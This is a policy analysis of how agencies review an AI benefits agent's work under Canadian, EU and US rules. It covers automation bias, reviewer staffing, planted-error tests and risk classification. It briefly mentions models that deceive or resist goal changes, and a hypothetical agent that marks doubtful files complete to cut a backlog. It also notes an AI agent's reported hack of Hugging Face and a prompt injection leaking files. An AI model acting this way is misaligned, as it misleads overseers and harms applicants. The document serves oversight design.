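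Explanations can make people's decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with the help of a machine's recommendation. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced their accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that simple explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and people have a reason to care about the result. Both findings could be true if explanations help people who use them to check the answer and mislead those who accept them as proof. Language models write fluent explanations whether or not they are right, so officers are at particular risk of being misled.

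Green and Chen's 2021 study of government decisions, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, found that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. But a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. Officers who disagree with it in 5 per cent of cases could catch every mistake if it is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, but at most a quarter of the mistakes if it is wrong in 20 per cent.

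In May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO had also spoken to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

The people in these studies judged scores, categories or single recommendations, and none of them supervised an agent. Supervising one could be easier in some respects, since an officer can read an email and see that it is going to the wrong person, but can't tell whether a risk score of 0.5 is wrong just by reading it. But an agent also requires attention far more often. A department should measure how often its officers approve an action without opening anything, how often they switch to automatic approval if the software allows it,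 and how often they stop the agent partway through. These figures would be more informative than the number of final decisions officers sign.

### How many officers the benefits agent would need

The department could have people check the agent's work in three obvious ways. The table is based on the assumption that an officer spends the whole 7.5-hour workday checking.

| What officers check each day | Time per check | Total hours | Officers |
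|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 tool calls | 30 seconds | 333 | 44 |
| The 3,000 calls that change or send something | 2 minutes | 100 | 13 |
| The 1,000 final decisions | 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |

Checking all 40 of the agent's tool calls, at 30 seconds each, takes 20 minutes per application. An officer could read the source documents and write independent reasons in 15 minutes, so the department would do better to switch the agent off. The checks would also miss some errors. Thirty seconds is enough to confirm that the agent opened a bank statement, but probably not that it understood it. And because a folder the agent never opens produces no tool call, an officer could approve all 40 calls, each of them sensible, without learning that the proof of the woman's rent was in an unopened folder.

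An officer who checks only the 3,000 consequential calls can stop an email before it reaches the wrong person, but learns much less about the 37 calls that came before. A request to mark a file as complete looks the same whether or not the file is complete. In two minutes, the officer can look for a payslip but can't also work out what else the agent should have fetched.

Checking final decisions is the cheapest option and the closest to what lawmakers usually have in mind. But by the time the officer sees the case, the agent has already sent its email and changed the status. The officer reads that the woman's income is $2,700 and has five minutes to consider where the figure came from. If the agent has wrongly marked an application as incomplete, the officer may never see it, because the application is waiting for a document and there is no decision to sign.

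An officer who spends five minutes on each decision and takes no breaks handles 90 a day. If each tool call succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 39 of the 1,000 applications contain a faulty step, so each officer sees three or four a day. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare. A more reliable agent would therefore make the officers' job harder, because an officer who saw only one faulty application a day would have to stay alert through 89 good ones.

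The EDPS's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. For the benefits agent, adding a second reviewer would double the staff time under the third option to 167 hours, or 22 officers.

An ordinary program can compare the file with the agent's log and list the documents the agent did not open. If the file holds 25 documents and the agent opened 18, the officer's screen would show the other seven by name. The list takes a few seconds to read and doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It wouldn't cover records in other databases that the agent could have searched, but it would give the officer somewhere to start.

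### The officer as scapegoat

Critics object that these rules do more to shift blame than to prevent mistakes. Green and Wagner, who both study human oversight of algorithms, made this argument at an event in 2024. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they warned that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by a system's design or by the decision to use it, in which case human review is only a superficial fix for a broken process.

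This could easily happen with the benefits agent. A manager chooses the agent, tells it to keep the backlog down and gives 11 officers five minutes per case. An officer signs the decision refusing the woman benefits. When she wins her appeal, the record shows that a trained official with full authority approved a wrong decision, but omits the official's 89 other cases that day.

The rules may also encourage departments to buy worse systems. If everyone expects an officer to catch the errors, there is less pressure to find them before launch. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers had counted on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

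An older and more basic version of the objection comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task". Her description fits a system that balances thousands of variables, but it fits the benefits agent less well, because any competent officer can tell a gift from a wage by reading the bank statement and, if necessary, asking the applicant. The officer's main problems are a shortage of time and a misleading summary, and the department can do something about both.

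The critics are right about the rules as most organisations could apply them. The Joint Research Centre's results give no reason to think that having a person sign off on decisions will make an unfair system fair. But removing the officer would not make the agent more accurate, and the woman would have nobody to talk to before the refusal took effect. The evidence against unplanned review is much stronger than the evidence against review that a department designs and tests, which researchers have studied less.

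### Making the review work

The department can begin by spending its officers' time unevenly. It could let the agent send emails without approval if they use a fixed template and go to the address on record, with an ordinary program to enforce both conditions. The template should ask the applicant to log in to her account and should never name a medical document, because the address may be out of date. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily emails meet the conditions and officers approve the other 100. The full scheme might look like this:

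| Check | Number per day | Time per check | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails outside the template | 100 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Refusals, from the source documents | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 |
| Approvals of benefits | 800 | 5 minutes | 67 |
| Complete logs, chosen at random | 100 | 10 minutes | 17 |
| **Total** | | | **137** |

This takes 18 officers. It takes more time than a quick look at every final decision, but only a little over half of the 250 hours the department would need to work through all 1,000 cases from the documents. It also covers some things the simpler options miss. Officers see the unusual emails before the agent sends them, and the random logs can reveal applications stuck in the wrong status. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate for logs.

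Sampling has limits, as the EDPS points out in its earlier report. It usually finds an error after the decision has taken effect, and it does nothing for people whose cases nobody picks. This scheme uses sampling only to supplement the review of individual decisions, so it should be compatible with the ICO's view of spot checks. The department could also sample more heavily from groups for whom the agent performs badly.

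The agency then has to check whether the officers are catching errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends what it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation plants misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

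For the benefits agent, the most useful planted errors would be ones an officer can't detect from the summary alone. A test file could contain a rent receipt that the agent never opened, or a transfer from a relative that the summary describes as wages. The applicants would have to be fictional so that a missed error harms nobody. If each of the 18 officers received two such files a day, the department would have 720 results after 20 working days, or 40 per officer.

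Suppose the officers catch 504 of the 720 planted errors, or 70 per cent. If real errors are about as hard to spot, and 39 applications a day contain one, the officers miss about 12 a day. The department could give the catch rate to the reviewer, the auditor or a court. It is far better evidence of meaningful involvement than an override rate, because the department knows how many errors there were to find. The estimate would be too optimistic if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, so someone should base new test files on mistakes that come to light in appeals.

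Officers may see these tests as a trap, and the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. The department can reduce this risk by telling officers about the tests in advance, giving them their own results quickly, and using the totals to judge the process before judging any individual. The EDPS checklist also calls for investigating the root causes of a failure instead of looking for someone to blame.

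Time targets also need care, because most offices set a minimum number of cases per day, or are tempted to, and Robodebt shows the harm this can do. The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift. In the scheme above, an officer who checks only refusals should handle no more than 30 in a 7.5-hour day. If refusals rose to 300 a day, checking them would take 75 hours instead of 50. The department would have to find more officers or let the queue grow, and it should not cut the time for each case from 15 minutes to ten.

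Officers should also be able to stop the whole agent, not only reject one recommendation. The checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority, which staff can use without fear of reprisal when they suspect a fault affecting many cases. An officer who notices three refusals in a morning that count family gifts as wages has probably found a fault in the agent, and correcting those three files won't help the applicants on other officers' lists.

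Finally, under the checklist, frequent intervention is a sign that a system isn't ready for use. If officers keep finding serious errors, the department should withdraw the agent or narrow its job until the errors are fixed. It could, for instance, let the agent fetch and list documents but not recommend refusals, so that officers would read the woman's bank statement before seeing any interpretation of it.

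## The EU AI Act and agents without a single intended purpose

Narrowing the benefits agent's job can also change which legal duties apply to it. Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so an agency that builds the benefits agent for itself is both provider and deployer.

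Intended purpose is a workable test for the benefits agent, which has one job. It is much harder to apply to a general office agent, which can write minutes one day and rank people waiting for social housing the next, without any change to the software.

### Listed uses and exceptions

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. One listed use is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits.

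The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 and published only this draft, on 19 May. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the software vendor Secure Privacy expected the final version by the end of the year.

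Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class under the AI Act, although it can take a decision outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change what a system is for. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough for an exception.

A provider can exempt a listed system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task, but sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" isn't, because it involves a judgement about the case. A tool that gives an officer general references to the law is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome is not. A provider can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means evaluating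 personal aspects such as their health or economic situation.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It has to record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### The benefits agent under the test

Suppose an agency in an EU country uses the benefits agent. The table shows how the draft would probably treat four of its tasks if a separate system performed each one.

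| Task | Probable class |
|---|---|
| Finding and indexing files | Exempt, as preparation |
| Flagging an incomplete form | Exempt, as a procedural task |
| Summarising medical reports | Exempt if the officer must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Recommending approval or refusal | High-risk |

The agent recommends decisions, so it is high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a nearly identical system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler.

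The agency could not avoid this by dividing the work among three agents, although a gap in Canada's scope test might let a Canadian department do so. The Commission treats several systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and it applies this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a listed purpose. An agent that only checked whether applications were complete would therefore be high-risk if it passed its results to the agent that recommended refusals.

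If the agency removed the recommendation and kept the summary, the outcome would be less clear. The medical reports example suggests that the system would be exempt. But the draft also denies the exceptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the draft would exempt a simple summarising program but not an agent that wrote the same summary.

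The stricter answer seems right for the benefits agent. A summary that put the woman's income at $2,700 and left out her brother would have settled her case without recommending anything. Producing it also means evaluating her economic situation, which looks like profiling. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has also warned that even simple "preparatory" tools can materially influence decisions about social benefits, according to BABL AI's *EU Rights Agency Warns Gaps in High-Risk AI Assessments*. An exemption would be reasonable if the benefits agent only fetched and listed documents.

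The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy, security, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the system's level of autonomy, which Canada's questionnaire does not measure. A stop button that took effect only after the benefits agent had finished an application would be a poor design, because the agent could still email the wrong address after someone pressed it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

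The AI Act does not require an outsider to check the benefits agent before launch. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can involve an outside assessment body. Providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, with no equivalent of Canada's peer review.

### An office agent that ranks applicants

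The agency also buys a general office agent, which its staff use to write minutes, search files and answer email. An official then asks it to rank 300 applications for social housing by urgency. The Commission lists a system for this purpose as high-risk because it directly affects access to housing, but the vendor never described its product as a housing tool.

The vendor's marketing may determine whether an agent is high-risk. Under the draft's general principles, if a vendor presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Once the rules apply, an agent advertised as suitable for any office task would be high-risk from the day it went on sale. The vendor would have the provider's duties, and the agency would have the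 deployer's.

This rule would stop vendors from profiting from uses they disclaim. It would also be very broad, because it could make most general assistants high-risk, even in offices that only use them to write meeting minutes. If the rule remains after the consultation, vendors will probably respond by clearly excluding the listed uses in every document.

The agency, which bought the software to write minutes, may then take on a provider's duties under Article 25. This happens when a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. It also happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The agency would have to produce the technical documentation, manage the risks and assess the system's compliance.

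The July amendments require the original vendor to give a new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The vendor does not have to help the agency in these ways if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which also keeps its own product out of the high-risk class. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools, but a vendor that has forbidden a use has little reason to sign one.

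It is unclear whether a single request can change a system's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies, and it treats some foreseeable uses outside it as misuse. If one request is enough, any official can make the agency a provider by asking the agent to rank applicants. Otherwise, officials could use it to rank applicants every week without anyone taking on a provider's duties. A court would probably find a change of purpose more readily if a manager had told staff to use the agent for ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

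Canada's directive avoids this problem because it applies to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, whatever the vendor intended. A Canadian department would still have to find out that the official had made the request.

The agency can reduce the risk before the guidelines are published. It could deny the office agent access to housing and benefits files, which is more reliable than telling staff not to ask. Officials could still paste applications into the agent, so the agency should also search the agent's logs for requests to rank, score or select people.

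### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 contains the Act's closest equivalent to an algorithmic impact assessment. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III, it must assess how using it may affect fundamental rights. The duty also covers private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must contain six elements, according to the text of the Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces with the amendments marked.

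| Required element | What the agency might write about the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the system | Checking applications, summarising files and recommending decisions |
| The period and frequency of use | 1,000 applications every working day for two years |
| The categories of people affected | Applicants, their children, and relatives who appear on bank statements |
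| The specific risks of harm to them | Refusal because a gift counted as income; an email about medical documents sent to an old address |
| The human oversight | An officer reads the source documents before each refusal |
| The response if harm occurs | Stop the agent, reopen similar cases and handle complaints |

The agency then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It has to update the assessment if any of the elements changes. As a public authority, it also registers its use of the system in the EU database, with a summary of the findings. *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a guide by the law firm Timelex, adds that the Act encourages but does not require public-sector deployers to consult affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

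The open-ended question about risks suits an agent better than Canada's fixed questions about one decision, because an agency can consider the risks of every tool that has an effect outside the agent. But a careless agency could answer with only "incorrect recommendations". The agency must also take into account the provider's information about the system, so a gap in that information can carry over into the assessment.

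The assessment is unlikely to cover the housing request, because it must come before the first use, and here the first high-risk use begins when the official submits the request.

FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. In a press release about the report, FRA (2025) argued that self-assessments work only when independent bodies with enough staff, money and expertise oversee them.

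### Rating each right separately

Article 27 does not prescribe a method for rating the risks. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who examined the article in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), has since written one for the Commission's research directorate in a note titled *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (May 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the note is for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects.

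The note states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and it doesn't mention the July amendments. According to its footnotes, Mantelero consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024. An agency can use the method, which Mantelero designed to align with the Act, but following it does not prove compliance with Article 27. The amended article requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, to develop a separate questionnaire for deployers.

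For each right, the assessor rates the likelihood and the severity of harm as low, medium, high or very high. These ratings reflect the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its seriousness and the difficulty of reversing it. Mantelero doesn't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

Suppose the agency rates the benefits agent's risk as low for equal treatment, medium for access to social assistance and very high for privacy, because the email tool accepts any address. On a scale from 1 for low to 4 for very high, the average would be 2.3, a little above medium. Under Mantelero's method, the privacy risk remains very high until the agency fixes the email tool. Canada's formula adds everything into one total, so low scores elsewhere can offset a serious problem.

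Canada's number has the advantage of determining the department's duties. Under the EU Act, the system's purpose determines its class before the agency starts the Article 27 assessment, and a very high rating does not by itself prohibit the agency from using the system. Two assessors could also disagree about whether a risk is medium or high, whereas anyone can check the Canadian arithmetic. For an agent, the likelihood rating would be little more than a guess unless someone had tested the agent on realistic files.

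Many agencies will already have a data protection impact assessment, and the July amendments let them refer to it or copy relevant parts into the Article 27 assessment. This saves work, but Mantelero warns that data protection assessments in practice give limited attention to other rights. A data protection assessment of the benefits agent might analyse the misdirected email thoroughly but barely mention people who wrongly lose their benefits.

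### When the duties begin

Providers' and deployers' duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still being developed.

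The later date of 2 August 2030 in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) comes from a transitional rule for systems intended for public authorities. The rule covers only those systems already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply. An agency that launched the benefits agent in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, while one that launched a new design in January 2028 would have to comply at once. The earlier agent would process roughly 670,000 applications in the 32 months between the start of the high-risk rules and August 2030.

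A significant change to the system's design ends this grace period. A vendor will probably replace the language model inside an agent several times in 32 months, and at least some of those replacements should count as significant. But as in Canada, the agency and the vendor could describe each one as routine maintenance.

### Duties on the makers of the most capable models

The Act has a separate set of duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the benefits agent. The strictest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely and could significantly affect the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Under Article 55, the maker of such a model must evaluate it, including by testing it with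 attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must consider what the model can do, what it tends to do (such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals), what tools it may have, and how closely people will oversee it. Each company then decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

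This is closer to the problem of misaligned agents than anything in Annex III or Article 27. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Days before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

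Little of the resulting analysis has to reach the agency. Model makers must document a model's capabilities and limitations for organisations that build their own systems on it, so the agency would receive this documentation if it built the benefits agent itself. If it bought a finished agent, it would depend on what the vendor passed on. Model makers send the full safety report to the AI Office, and the Code calls for them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate, all within the company that makes the model: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

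### Whether the two sets of duties cover a deployment

On paper, the two sets of duties fit together well. The model maker knows the most about whether its model deceives people or resists correction, and having every benefits office in Europe repeat that research would be wasteful. The provider of the benefits agent tests the complete system for accuracy and security. The agency knows the applicants and can judge how a missed payment would affect them. Article 25 connects these organisations through written agreements, which should cover the information and technical access the provider needs from the model maker.

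But misaligned behaviour in one office may be too minor for the model maker to address and too technical for the agency to recognise. For example, the manager's instruction about the backlog could lead the benefits agent to mark doubtful files as complete. The agency can still shut the agent down at any time, so this isn't the loss of control that the Code describes. The vendor tested the agent before the manager added the instruction. The agency's rights assessment lists wrongful refusals, but nobody there knew that the model tends to take shortcuts under pressure. Each organisation could have worked carefully without anyone testing this model with this instruction.

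Split supervision could also slow the response. The amended Act gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own model, while national authorities supervise the public bodies that use them. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against the vendor, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At 200 refusals per working day, the agency would refuse about 17,000 people in that time. The national authority could still act against the agency, and the agency could switch the agent off.

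The gap is smallest when the agency builds its own agent for a purpose on the list. The agency is then both provider and deployer, so it has to test the whole system, monitor it in use and assess its effects on people. It can't assume that somebody else has checked the manager's instruction. An agency that buys the agent depends more on its contract. The gap is largest for the office agent, because the model maker's duties apply but there may be nobody with a provider's duties for the housing ranking. Better tests of models can't fix this, since the model may be working exactly as its maker intended.

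An agency that buys the benefits agent can close much of the gap itself. Its contract could require the vendor to disclose any tendency of the agent to take shortcuts, including findings from the model maker. The agency could then list "marks files complete to reduce the backlog" among the specific risks in its Article 27 assessment and test for it whenever a manager changes the agent's instructions.

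## The United States rules for high-impact AI in federal agencies

A federal agency in the United States would first have to decide whether the benefits agent needs an impact assessment. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI and apply six other safeguards to them. Other uses need none of the seven, although general rules on privacy and security still apply.

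Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum that had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) later added rules on buying language models but left M-25-21 in force. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so an applicant could not rely on it in court if an agency skipped the impact assessment.

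### What counts as high-impact

An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, employment or critical government services. The wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so an agent's recommendation need not be the only important reason for the decision.

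M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and hiring. One covers deciding on requests for critical benefits, checking whether people remain eligible, and detecting fraud. The benefits agent clearly falls into this category. To remove it from the high-impact class, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it doesn't meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary.

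The presumption is weaker than it looks because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, and whether a system does so is often the point in dispute. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact. Having a human reviewer doesn't determine whether the AI is high-impact.

### How much the officer reads

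*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) contains the most detailed official interpretation of the test. Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. OPM consulted OMB about the guidance, but the guidance does not bind OMB or cover benefits. However, one of its examples is close to the benefits agent's work. In that example, AI "locates, extracts, and summarizes" an applicant's documents, and an official then decides whether the applicant is eligible.

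In OPM's view, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if the official independently reviews the documents and justifies the decision from them, but it is one if officials simply ratify it, whatever the official procedure says. The officer who refused the woman after reading only the summary would have made the agent high-impact. If the officer had read her whole file, the same agent making the same recommendation would probably not have been high-impact.

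Kupor expects officials to consider "the entirety of the package", which partly addresses the problem of selected evidence. But officials can't consider a record that never reached the file. If the agent fails to search the housing database, the officer can read every page and still not know that proof of the woman's rent exists. The agent's search has then affected the decision without being its principal basis.

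The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used similar reasoning for ELITE, a tool from Palantir. FedScoop reported that DHS did not consider ELITE high-impact because the tool outputs only address data. An agency could argue the same about an agent that only fetches files.

OPM's approach is also circular. Whether a use is high-impact depends on how carefully officers review its output, but the duty to monitor the use applies only if it is high-impact. Kupor partly addresses this by making sampling a condition of the exemption and by offering template wording that commits an agency to revisit its decision if an audit finds the review isn't working. An agency could also test its officers with planted errors before relying on their review to keep an agent out of the high-impact class.

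Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets hired by summarising and recommending candidates, yet still escape the safeguards. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) also reports that OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

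### Actions without a decision

The definition covers actions as well as decisions, which matters more for an agent than for a scoring model. When the benefits agent sends an email without an officer's approval, its output is the whole basis for the action, so the agency only has to ask whether the effect is significant. The table applies the test to five of the agent's outputs, assuming that OMB would accept OPM's reasoning for benefits.

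| What the agent does | What the officer does first | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends refusal | Reads the whole file | Not high-impact |
| Recommends approval | Reads only the summary | High-impact |
| Marks an application incomplete | Nothing | High-impact if this delays the benefit |
| Emails a list of missing medical documents | Nothing | High-impact if the effect on privacy is significant |
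| Emails a request to log in to an account | Nothing | Not high-impact |

Refusals do more harm than approvals, so an agency has good reason to check them more carefully. Oddly, the first two rows show that if it does, the approvals, not the refusals, make the agent high-impact.

The third row follows OPM's view of software that looks for missing documents before a job offer. Kupor points out that even delaying an offer affects someone's access to employment, so an official must check the documents before acting on any flag that could remove a candidate. The benefits agent itself changes the application's status, which puts the application on hold.

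M-25-21 also states that harm can occur when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", such as asking an applicant for a missing payslip. This passage describes risks but doesn't widen the definition of high-impact AI.

The reference to actions gives agencies a better starting point than Canada's questionnaire, whose questions concern the effects of "the decision". But Anex-Ries notes that agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact because it doesn't make a decision directly. An agency that considers only direct decisions will overlook the emails.

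### The seven practices

Agencies must first test a high-impact use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If they cannot access the model itself, they can query it and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results. Querying alone would not test the benefits agent's emails, so the agency would need the same kind of test copy as a Canadian reviewer. M-25-21 also recommends checking that vendors do not train their AI on the test data.

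The second practice is the AI impact assessment. It covers the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's capability, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and savings, and a schedule for reassessment. It is partly a business case because it covers benefits and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can be a colleague of the project team, whereas Canada recommends experts from outside the department. M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish the assessment.

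An agency must plan to reassess the system after a significant modification, defined as a change to the system or its context that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. This definition suits agents well and could cover even the manager's instruction to keep the backlog down, which leaves the software unchanged.

Third, agencies must monitor the system for unforeseen circumstances and changes after launch, with periodic human review where feasible. An agency could meet part of this duty by rerunning a fixed set of applications whenever the vendor updates the model. Fourth, agencies must regularly train the people who operate the system, with training specific to that system and how they use it.

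The fifth is suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. For the benefits agent, this could be an ordinary program that blocks any email to an address not on file. M-25-21 does not require a person to make the final decision, which some officials will welcome. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, thought the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in that role. Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges" and monitor them continuously. But an agency that removes the officer can no longer argue that the officer's review justifies each decision, so staff cuts should bring more agents into the high-impact class if agencies apply the test honestly.

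Sixth, agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. They can use their existing appeals process. The woman could appeal a refusal this way, but it is less clear what she could appeal if the agent left her application waiting for a document she had already sent. The seventh practice is to let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

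None of the seven items mentions an agent's tools, its permissions, or differences between its runs. M-25-21 lists deliberate manipulation as a source of risk, but its example is someone causing an AI to misclassify an input. A prompt injection could also make the benefits agent send someone else's file.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people should be able to opt out when possible. The memo doesn't say how large a limited pilot can be. At 1,000 applications a day, a pilot of 20 working days would produce about 4,000 refusals if one in five applications were refused. Canada's directive would cover the pilot from its first real application.

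The chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. But the same officer is responsible for promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", which is an awkward role for someone who decides whether to waive safeguards.

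Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Stopping an agent safely takes some planning, because it may have written to hundreds of applicants whose replies no one at the agency is expecting.

### Compliance after the deadline

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 inventories, 69 per cent more than the year before. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent, measured from a lower 2024 total. Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. They left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. The public can't tell from a blank entry whether a safeguard is missing or just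 unreported.

Agencies have also used the principal basis test to remove systems from the high-impact class. Brookings matched about 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32, more than half of them on the basis of this test. Another 110 uses fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but were not labeled as such, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

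FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories.

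Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't need a waiver because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

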